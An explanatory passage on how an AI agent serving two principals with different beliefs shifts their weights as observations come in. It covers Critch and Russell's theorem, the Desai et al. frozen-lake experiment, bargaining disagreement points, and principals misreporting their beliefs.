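This could become very harsh, because the weights shift with every observation. If B assigns each observation a probability 1% lower than A does, then after a thousand observations B's relative weight falls to less than a twenty-thousandth of its starting value. B could lose nearly everything by being slightly worse at forecasting, in disputes unrelated to what it wanted. The founders could limit the stakes by guaranteeing each commander a minimum, but each would then give up some of the gains it expects from betting.

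Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that works this way. They combined the two principals' problems into one, so standard planning methods can find an efficient policy. The agent acts as if a hidden coin had decided whose beliefs are true and whose goal counts, and it updates its estimate of how the coin landed.

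The agent moved around a grid representing a frozen lake. Its two principals wanted it to reach different goals. Principal 1 believed every move would work as intended, while Principal 2 believed the ice was slippery, so a fifth of moves would go wrong.

When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for Principal 2's goal, then turned towards Principal 1's after eight successful moves in a row. When the ice was slippery, the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and stayed there.

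Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing side would see its prospects along the way, by running 100 simulations from each position under that side's beliefs. Principal 2 remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. Principal 1 lost hope after the first slip. Desai and colleagues warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The principals in the experiment couldn't end it, so the results don't show how well an agreement would hold up if they could.

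### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy of serving player 1 and ignoring player 2 is also efficient. The commanders still need a bargaining solution to choose among the efficient policies, and that solution requires a disagreement point.

Differences in belief can make the disagreement point itself a problem. Suppose the servant doesn't exist yet, and A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a race to build one, while B thinks its own chance is 60%. A won't accept less than 70% of the servant's effort. B won't accept less than 36%, which it values as much as a 60% chance of getting all of it. No fixed division satisfies both, because these minimum shares add up to 106%.

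A bet might save the deal. The commanders could build the servant together and ask it who would have won the race. A would get 96% of the effort if the answer is A, and 10% if it is B. By their own beliefs, A expects 0.702 and B expects 0.649, so both prefer the bet to racing. They would have to trust the servant's answer and accept it if they lost.

Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If Bob has seen the bakery's order book and Alice hasn't, she shouldn't bet with him as though they just had different hunches. She could offer him some of her weight in exchange for his information, but Critch leaves open how to arrange such a trade. A superintelligence could tell them both what it expects, which would remove many of their disagreements if they believed it.

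Commanders can lie about their beliefs as well as their wishes. Suppose Alice and Bob use the Nash solution with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, and Bob says he is only 60% sure that the cake will be green. The bet now looks worse for him than for her, so the solution has the robot share a red cake with a probability of 37.5% instead of always giving it all to Alice. Bob, who is really 90% sure of green, now expects 27.75 instead of 27, while Alice's expectation falls from 27 to 23.6.
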